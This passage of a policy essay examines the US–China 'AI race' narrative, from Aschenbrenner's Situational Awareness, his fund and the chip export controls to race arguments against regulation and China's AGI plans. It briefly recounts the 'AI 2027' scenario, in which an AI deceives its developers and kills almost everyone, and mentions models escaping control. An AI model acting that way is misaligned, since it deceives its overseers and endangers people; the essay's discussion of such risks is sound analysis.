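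In the Armstrong model, that advice makes a race safer only if it increases the leader's lead by a larger factor than it increases the enmity between the teams. With two teams and full information, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by the enmity. A leader that doubles its lead can therefore be twice as careful, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But he also tells his readers that the loser may never recover, which raises enmity. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4 allowed a safety level of 0.5. If his advice doubles the lead to 0.4 but his account of the stakes raises enmity to 1, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. If enmity had already been at 1, the same advice would have cut the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%.

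Many people in AI safety saw the essay as a betrayal. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some in the field "basically think he sold out", while others agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had publicised them. But Carl Shulman, who studied the dangers of racing in *Racing to the Precipice* with Armstrong and Bostrom, became the fund's director of research.

### Readers in Washington

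The essay spread quickly. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it for a general audience within three weeks. In August the national security website Lawfare published a reply, Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), which questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date. Ivanka Trump praised the essay on social media in September, about six weeks before her father won the presidential election. Her post shows that the essay had reached the family, but she held no office, and the post is not evidence that the essay affected any decision.

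Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around and that Aschenbrenner has held private talks with some of them, but it doesn't name any. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was at OpenAI at the same time, told the magazine that his first reaction was "Oh man, another one", but that after reading it he thought some general would pick it up and decide to act on it. A specialist in AI governance said that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. If that is right, the essay brought the laboratories' beliefs to Washington sooner than they would otherwise have arrived.

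### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that Congress set up in 2000 to advise it. The first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's November 2024 annual report, is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI supplies a "DX" rating. This is the highest priority under American defence procurement rules, and it obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

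The chapter gives almost no reasons for this. It describes Chinese investment in AI, chips and cloud computing at length and concludes that America leads in most of them. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the full 793-page report for *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that America build it. He also points out that the report defines AGI incoherently, requiring it both to be "as good as or better than" humans and to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely asked Helberg for comment but had received no reply by publication.

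The commissioner Michael Kuiken explained the thinking more fully in an interview with Axios (2025), saying it was critical for America to be the first mover. He said he had put the idea to his colleagues himself, arguing that they should expect China to surprise them at any time and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead. This argument does not need evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, because under it, a lack of evidence is itself a reason to worry. When Axios asked Kuiken about the risk of humans losing control of AGI, he replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". This first response addressed which government would control AGI rather than whether any government could, though he went on to acknowledge that there were risks to confront.

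No public statement by a commissioner links the recommendation to Aschenbrenner, and Kuiken did not mention him in the interview. The chapter says it draws on a February 2024 hearing, consultations with experts, and open-source research. The hearing took place four months before the essay appeared, but the consultations or the research could have included the essay. Kuiken also had other ways of hearing about AGI. He had been national security adviser to Senator Chuck Schumer, who held a series of closed forums on AI in 2023, including one on doomsday scenarios.

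The idea also predates Aschenbrenner's essay. Altman proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, mentions the essay and the recommendation close together but doesn't say that one led to the other. It adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years and that the essay brought the discussion into the mainstream. Gladstone had been working on the question for a year, so it must have started around the time the essay came out, or earlier.

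The essay and the commission's AGI recommendation match only in part. Both propose a wartime-style project that works through contracts with companies. But Aschenbrenner's most urgent practical demand was to protect the laboratories from spies, and he gave a whole chapter to controlling superintelligence. The recommendation covers neither security against spies nor control of superintelligence. Commissioners had very probably heard of the essay by November 2024, and it may have made the proposal sound less eccentric. The only evidence of a stronger influence is that the two proposals are similar and the essay came first.

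### What became of it

In February 2025 Kuiken and his colleagues were still presenting the report to members of Congress, which Axios described as largely occupied with the budget. Congress did not create the programme that year, but its December defence bill required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI policy, a far smaller step. In November President Trump had launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to give scientists AI tools and government data, not to build AGI.

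Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre venture that Trump announced with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025, comes closer to the scale Aschenbrenner had in mind. But it is a private venture, and in March 2024, before the essay came out, the press had already reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a data centre called Stargate.

Other decisions went against the essay. Aschenbrenner had insisted that no Middle Eastern dictator should control AI infrastructure, yet in May 2025 the administration backed an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that he leaned against the Manhattan Project as a model for AGI. He later joined the White House and helped draft its AI Action Plan, which is subtitled "Winning the Race" and relies on private companies. Dubach scores the essay's predictions in *Aschenbrenner's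 Receipts* and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

The commission has kept its definition of AGI, but its staff have become more interested in other issues. *Two Loops*, a working paper from March 2026, warns that China could gain an advantage by using AI throughout its factories, even if America succeeds in limiting the chips available for training. A crash programme to reach AGI first would do little to prevent that.

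### Did the fund move money or follow it?

Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness LP, started in 2024 with $100 million, according to New York Times figures cited in Entrepreneur's *This 24-Year-Old Hedge Fund Prodigy Was Called the 'Nostradamus of AI'*. Early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Fortune reported that by autumn 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% in the first half of that year.

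The fund then grew very fast, helped by borrowed money. It gained 270% between January and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*. Reports of its peak size range from about $30 billion, in Entrepreneur, to $45 billion, a CNBC figure cited in The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. In July AI shares fell and the fund's lenders demanded repayment. According to Buchwald (2026), in *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, the fund had to sell most of its public holdings at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, on 30 July. Aschenbrenner reportedly compared this to a bank run. About $8 billion remained, according to Entrepreneur.

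Stanciuc (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value*, reported that the fund made a new $400 million bet a week later. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes how the fund then rebuilt a large portfolio of AI shares and options just before another fall in October. By November, Aschenbrenner was considering a relaunch that would again use borrowed money, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

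A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital" to the race, but most of the fund's purchases gave companies no money directly. When a fund buys a chipmaker's shares from another investor, the chipmaker benefits only if the demand raises its share price and makes it cheaper to raise money later. The fund's $459 million position in Intel options in early 2025 gave Intel no cash either. Its private investments, which include Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX, can provide capital directly, because a company that sells new shares can spend the proceeds on researchers and computers.

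The timing also suggests that Aschenbrenner followed the boom. He wrote in the essay that boardroom plans had already grown from $10 billion computing clusters to $100 billion ones. He had bet on Nvidia in early 2023, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled in the year before he published. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $200 billion on capital investment in 2024, when his fund was still tiny.

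Aschenbrenner had some influence on other investors. Fortune reports that after DeepSeek's release of R1 sent AI shares down in January 2025, a major technology fund held on to its shares because an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine". The Straits Times adds that investors studied his quarterly filings for clues to the next big trade. His influence may have supported share prices slightly, especially in 2026, but there is no sign that it led anyone to build a data centre they would not otherwise have built.

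### "Not normative, but descriptive"

Aschenbrenner's critics say he is helping to create the world he describes. The former effective altruism strategist complained that Aschenbrenner's talk of a race "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson fears that officials who want to accelerate at all costs will use the essay even if Aschenbrenner disagrees with them. Lovely thinks the commission's report could lead to another missile gap, with the same unsupported claims about a rival.

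Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this, writing in *The Project* that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". On his account, AI companies will soon be worth trillions of dollars, their models will do the work of software engineers, and no government will be able to ignore this. Beijing will notice for the same reasons as Washington. On this view, the contest is coming whether or not anyone writes about it, and America should prepare while it is ahead.

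Aschenbrenner has a point about Beijing. Chinese officials did not need his essay to notice ChatGPT, which had alarmed China's AI industry in late 2022, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. But his defence is weaker for the American side. He writes that the open question is when the government will act, and that "earlier seems better". He therefore wanted the project to start sooner, and if the essay worked as he intended, it would have hastened the contest even if the contest was inevitable. He also writes about what will happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party wakes up to AGI, which concedes that it had not done so by June 2024. An American crash programme launched then might have prompted it to.

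*Situational Awareness* compares people who saw AGI coming to Szilard, whose warning to Roosevelt achieved little until British scientists had shown that a bomb was practical. The essay's own example suggests that essays matter less than either side thinks. If AI follows the same course, demonstrations of what it can do will influence governments far more than predictions will.

### The entente and the threat of sabotage

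In October 2024 Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. In a section on peace and government, he recommends an "entente" of democracies, a term he credits to a forthcoming RAND paper. The democracies would secure their supply chains, scale up AI quickly, and restrict their adversaries' access to chips. They would then use military superiority as a stick and a share of AI's benefits as a carrot to bring more countries into the coalition.

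Amodei's entente is close to Aschenbrenner's plan without the state-run laboratory. Both men cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. They also both knew Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff. Aschenbrenner thanks her for formative discussions and was later engaged to her, according to Fortune. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute replied that the entente was a delusion, because a coalition that wins the race gains nothing if it can't control what it has built. Amodei's essay had no obvious influence on policy. When it appeared, America had been restricting chip exports to China for two years, and his company's business was already to scale quickly.

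*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, opposed a Manhattan Project four months after the commission's report. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They were hardly doves. Six weeks before the paper appeared, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war.

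"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that China would not let America build a superweapon unopposed. It says a project on that scale would be impossible to hide, and rivals would hack it, sabotage its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper predicts that this threat will deter every major power from racing to build superintelligence, much as the fear of retaliation deters nuclear attack. It calls the resulting stalemate "mutual assured AI malfunction". It still recommends that countries compete by making chips and drones at home, and that they cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

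Aschenbrenner had seen the same danger. He warned in *The Free World Must Prevail* that the incentives to strike first would be "tremendous", and he expected rivals to consider sabotage before accepting defeat. But he thought a big enough American lead would persuade them to negotiate instead. The two sides disagree about how a government behaves when it believes it is about to lose permanently. Both accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, so accepting this does not by itself commit anyone to a crash programme.

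### A vice president reads "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-writers published in April 2025, turns the argument into a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research, and China steals one of its models. By late 2027 OpenBrain has evidence that its newest system is deceiving it, but China is only months behind. In one ending the company and the government continue, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other they slow down and switch to a system they can supervise. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. The story is plainly a warning against racing.

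Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read "AI 2027" and worried about its subject. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that he feared Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI if America paused and China did not.

Vance's is the best-documented case of a senior American official reading a warning about superintelligence. He responded by worrying about China, but he already had that worry before the story appeared. Two months earlier, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, he had told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". After reading the story he sounded, if anything, slightly less sure of himself, treating loss of control of AI as a real possibility and suggesting no way to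 prevent it.

Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* puts "AI 2027" in the same category as Aschenbrenner's essay and finds such visions of competition hardly more reassuring than tales of a robot apocalypse. This is a little unfair to Kokotajlo, since the racers in his scenario all die. But a reader who already saw China as the main threat would find plenty in the story to confirm that view, including China's theft of the model.

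### Warnings as advertising

The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times in March 2023 that AI start-ups want people to be afraid, because a company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Two years earlier, the historian Lee Vinsel had coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats and amplifies an industry's claims about itself. A common example is GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, and the decision made headlines around the world. The company released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

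Commercial self-interest doesn't explain much about why people warn about AI. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before he proposed a company to build it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Many of the most alarming warnings come from people like Yudkowsky, who don't sell AI and want governments to shut down the companies' research. Warnings also create problems for the companies, because they invite regulation and can be used against them in lawsuits. In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei explains that Anthropic had said little about the benefits of AI partly because a company that dwells on them can sound like a propagandist.

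Aschenbrenner's essay was a sincere warning, but it also worked as an advertisement for his fund. Graham Duncan, a veteran investor who put his own money into the fund, told Fortune that he found the essay "provocative". In a podcast interview tied to the launch, Aschenbrenner said that investors could perhaps make a hundred times their money if markets began to price in AGI. The fund's investors were betting on a boom in chips and electricity, and the risk of losing control of AI gave them no reason to make that bet. They were attracted by the forecast that AGI was near and enormously valuable. Anthropic's 2023 presentation to investors had a similar appeal, since it offered them a share in a lead that nobody would be able to close.

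## Who spread the idea of a US–China AI race

American officials and executives had been talking about an AI race with China for seven years when Aschenbrenner published his essay. The most detailed study of who spread the idea is "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, which covers 2017 to 2025. It finds that the technology industry used the race narrative to argue for military partnerships, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls. Liu's article for Transformer, largely based on the study, compares what companies said about China in testimony, advertisements and policy submissions with what they wanted from the government at the time.

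The investigators are not neutral. Ó hÉigeartaigh spent years running a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Hashim edits Transformer, which depends on money from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. People in their position might prefer to blame industry, so the article's claim that the foundation's own grantees also shaped President Biden's policy is easier to believe.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a broader argument in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, he argues, and the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among American companies. He disputes the claim that both countries are racing to AGI and that the winner will dominate the world.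 The weaker claim, that America and China compete in AI and that this matters for trade and defence, is much harder to dispute. The people who spread the two claims only partly overlap.

### Beijing's plan and its American audience

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon made use of it. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank compared the moment to the space race. That same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could not keep pace without billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

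Zuckerberg was trying to win over the Chinese government in 2016, but two years later he used China to argue against regulation. In April 2018 he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his notes for the hearing, which included the answer that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

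Defence contractors wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we" would own AI or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies gained from the fear they encouraged, but this doesn't show that they caused the spending. The Pentagon had its own reasons to worry about China's armed forces, and the defence secretary, Mark Esper, was already asking technology companies for help in 2019.

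Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, companies would have cited China when asking for contracts and exemptions even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

### A commission with members from both camps

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Another member was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then directed a research agency for the American intelligence services. The Senate Intelligence Committee appointed him, as he recalls in *Jason Matheny Statement to the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023).

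The commission's 2021 report, which was about 750 pages long, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and work more closely with commercial AI companies, which would have helped the commissioners' own firms. It also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking machines. Those controls would cost American manufacturers sales, but none of these manufacturers had a seat on the commission.

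### The chip controls

The Commerce Department announced its export controls on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that they restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the software, machines and components China would need to make its own. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also covered chips that companies in other countries made with American technology.

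The department's ban on powerful chips applied only to those that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia got round it by selling Chinese customers versions of its best chips that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes a second. The department banned those as well in October 2023.

The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the policy to work at the national security commission, where Chris McGuire led research, and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Matheny founded and led CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy funded its launch in January 2019 with $55 million over five years and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had earlier run MIRI, was the foundation's investigator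 for the grant.

In April 2020 two CSET researchers set out much of the plan in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). They argued that China could build advanced chip factories only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it the equipment. By 2021 Saif Khan, Matheny, McGuire and two other CSET writers, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, had joined the Biden administration. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, backed them, and they began turning their ideas into rules. Several former officials call Chhabra a key architect of the policy.

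Biden wanted the controls to be narrow, but he told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China. In August 2022, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made work on the controls more urgent, but that it was already well under way.

Officials and think tanks produced the policy, the most important American measure against Chinese AI, and the companies with the most to lose opposed it. America's three largest makers of chip equipment hired a well-known lobbyist's firm and sent Congress and federal agencies a large number of letters. A former Commerce official recalls that Nvidia did not want the government to set any limit.

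### What the officials feared

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* blames the controls largely on ideas from the AI risk community. It argues that alignment researchers first popularised governing AI by restricting computing power. They worried about misuse in general, but in 2021 and 2022 the focus moved to China. It also says Washington took the idea of a decisive strategic advantage from Bostrom, who had not applied it to rivalry between great powers. Transformer agrees that fear of AGI partly drove the controls.

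The officials' own words support only some of this. Khan and Flynn cited advanced weapons and tools for surveillance and oppression as their reasons. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan says the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that officials justified them by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking. In February 2023, Matheny warned Congress as president of RAND that AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation. He asked for more intelligence on companies and agencies in authoritarian states, but did not mention AGI or a decisive advantage.

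These documents are all public, and an official who feared that China would build superintelligence first had good reason to talk about missiles instead, because many colleagues would have found the real worry eccentric. Buchanan says his group arrived in 2021 with beliefs about AI and computing power that it could not prove. He formed his own beliefs mainly because of the 2020 scaling laws paper by Amodei and colleagues, followed by GPT-3. In his case, a technical result seems to have mattered more than any warning about extinction.

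The timing also counts against a simple version of the critics' story. The first export controls came before ChatGPT. According to Transformer, the beliefs that AGI was imminent and that the first country to reach it would dominate became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT came out. These beliefs better explain the later tightening, especially the "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which limited exports of AI chips to much of the world.

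By then the risk community had more ways to influence Washington. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he had used it for a research fund and a training programme in technology policy. The foundation also supported fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Some restrictions would probably have come without any of these people. Trump's first administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and a year later it used the foreign direct product rule to stop Taiwan's largest chipmaker from supplying the company. It also pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines from China. But without them, a broad ban on AI chips in 2022 would have been much less likely, because few senior officials were then paying attention to AI. The ban is the clearest case of a foundation's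 spending on AI risk changing how America competes with China.

The ban was meant to slow China down, so if it changed when powerful AI will arrive, it may have delayed it. Its effect on competitive pressure is harder to judge because it probably increased both America's lead and the enmity between the two countries, which have opposite effects on safety in the Armstrong model. One observer called the ban an act of war, and China later restricted exports of critical minerals to the United States.

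### When safety advocates talk about a race

Concern about China wasn't always part of the case for AI safety. The Cairo Review quotes Amodei warning in 2017 that a race between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". According to Abiri, by July 2023 he was telling Congress that AI might pose extraordinarily grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries.

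Tarun Chhabra now works for Anthropic. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he says the company emphasises export controls because hardware will be America's advantage for the next several years. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in chip controls, because they hold back its Chinese competitors. Fear of Chinese AI and self-interest would both lead it to support these controls, so its support doesn't show how much each motive contributes.

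Other advocates use the language of a race to get people to listen. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation". He was trying to warn politicians who already cared about China, but a listener who accepted only the point about China would have left more determined to race.

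### Beating China as a reason not to regulate

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for catastrophic risks before release. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored it. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but his veto message did not mention China. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The China argument may have helped create opposition, but there is no evidence that it decided the outcome.

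Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this kind of argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He defines it as the belief that removing safety rules will make a country safer because it will then win the AI race. He thinks this belief rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down a great deal, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the rules would.

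On the first assumption, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that skips safety tests to gain a few months may therefore soon face a rival with the same capabilities, and neither will have the safeguards. His case against the second assumption is weaker because much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which factories have years to adapt to.

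Abiri writes that national security concerns are central to the security argument, and he does not think companies invented it just to make money. He sees something similar in Beijing, where regulators in 2023 dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. He admits that the evidence on China's motives is more circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in secret.

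The argument doesn't always work in Washington either. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters of the ban warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The companies had more success with the White House. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and cited competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright rules on training data. Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance but also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models.

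The plan, released in July 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers and faster government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also discouraged state AI rules. Many of the officials behind it came from the industry. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had invested in technology companies including xAI, and two other senior appointees came from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI.

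Several of these officials did not believe AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, one of Trump's AI advisers, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks said America would win when the world ran on American technology. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell China a chip that had been banned from sale there in April, in return for 15% of the revenue, and it later allowed sales of a more powerful one under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see the later decision as a sign that America has not been racing consistently either. An administration that believed China could gain permanent dominance by reaching AGI first would be very unlikely to sell it the chips to do so. Trump's officials seem to have taken the weaker claim about China from industry and dropped much of what the risk community had added.

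### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) reports that the order would have created a voluntary system for companies to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Officials had become worried about the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

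The postponement lasted 12 days at most. By 2 June Trump had issued an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Under the earlier draft, companies would have handed over their models between 14 and 90 days before release, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The longest review period may therefore have shrunk by two thirds.

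The president gave the race argument as his reason on the day he delayed the order, which is unusually direct evidence that the argument affects decisions. But he may not have thought of it himself. The news site Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay. The order would have affected Musk's AI company, xAI.

The argument can also work against companies that once used it. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that in September Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he saw it as a contest with China. By then, the people who wanted a slowdown included Altman and Amodei.

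### What is true in the narrative

Chinese leaders treat AI as strategically important. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told senior officials to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. CSIS's *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, testimony to a government commission, warns that China may be able to overtake America quickly in military use of AI. By some measures, Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones. A government that thinks war over Taiwan is possible has an obvious reason to care who has the better systems.

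These are good reasons for America to restrict chip sales and protect its laboratories, whether or not China is trying to build superintelligence. But they don't show that the two countries are racing toward the same goal. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, argues that the phrase "AI race" oversimplifies both countries' aims. These reasons also don't justify dropping safety tests at home, because a model that helps terrorists or escapes control would harm America even if an American company had built it first.

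Talk of a race can also weaken the position of people in China who want restraint. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US AI Action Plan came out. At a meeting there, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, which says America is in a race for global dominance. The participant said it made things very hard for those in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

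## Whether China has joined a race to superintelligence

If American talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy, Chinese plans, spending and public statements should have shifted in the direction Americans described after that talk began. China competes hard over chatbots, robots and chips, but it would do so even if nobody there had heard of superintelligence.

If China joined a race to superintelligence, the state would probably pool scarce chips in one programme, since no Chinese company has enough of its own. It would keep the best models secret. Its leaders would also set the explicit aim of reaching AGI before America, even if only in instructions to the people responsible.

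### Beijing's plans

China's broadest AI policy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, is meant to get AI into as many industries as possible. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The policy's most urgent aims are to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave its first owner permanent dominance.

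The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, goes slightly further. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian, translates one line as a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and is less loaded than the English one, according to Transformer. Qian replies that the drafters must have meant something other than general-purpose AI, because the plan lists general-purpose models separately. She still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (not convinced that AGI is near and all-important), partly because the plan's executive summary doesn't mention AGI.

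This line appeared after Americans had started talking about a race to AGI, but its origins seem to be mostly Chinese. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo called for attention to general AI. Two years later Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world, briefed a Politburo study session chaired by Xi. Qian also finds that the plan's pairing of general and specialised models matches what the head of the Shanghai AI Lab was saying in 2024. Research institutes had the ambition earlier. CSET concluded that China saw its research under the 2017 plan as moving towards general AI.

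Several specialists doubt that the Chinese government is racing to build superintelligence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI is now the technology Chinese leaders care most about. But he thinks they see it as a way to improve many industries, and do not treat each advance as a sign that AGI is close. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing on efficiency, adoption and robotics. Graham Webster of Stanford said he does not find America's "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion of AI.

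The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that the Party now sees general intelligence as attainable and necessary. It says the Party pursues this goal through a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies turn breakthroughs into products. So the lack of a single state laboratory may be only weak evidence that China isn't pursuing general intelligence. But Beijing would do much the same if it only wanted a strong AI industry, so these policies don't show which aim it has.

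Official vocabulary is a poor guide to what Chinese organisations are doing. Qian describes a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and a company, MiniMax, that said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Americans would call this recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build better AI, but neither organisation used the term. Qian expects that if Beijing did decide to race, it would put more into robots and less into a purely digital superintelligence than American laboratories do, because many Chinese scientists believe AGI needs a body.

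### Companies with larger ambitions

In July 2026 somebody leaked the minutes of a four-hour meeting between investors and Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder. According to *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Liang said AGI was the company's only main goal. He expected AI agents to lead to models that keep learning, then to AI that improves itself, and finally to robots. ChinaTalk argues in *The DeepSeek Thesis* that his conviction is hard to doubt because he has put in so much of his own money.

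Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has expressed a similar view, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. Some of this is salesmanship, and Qian notes that Zhipu's chief executive was describing his path to AGI just before the company went public.

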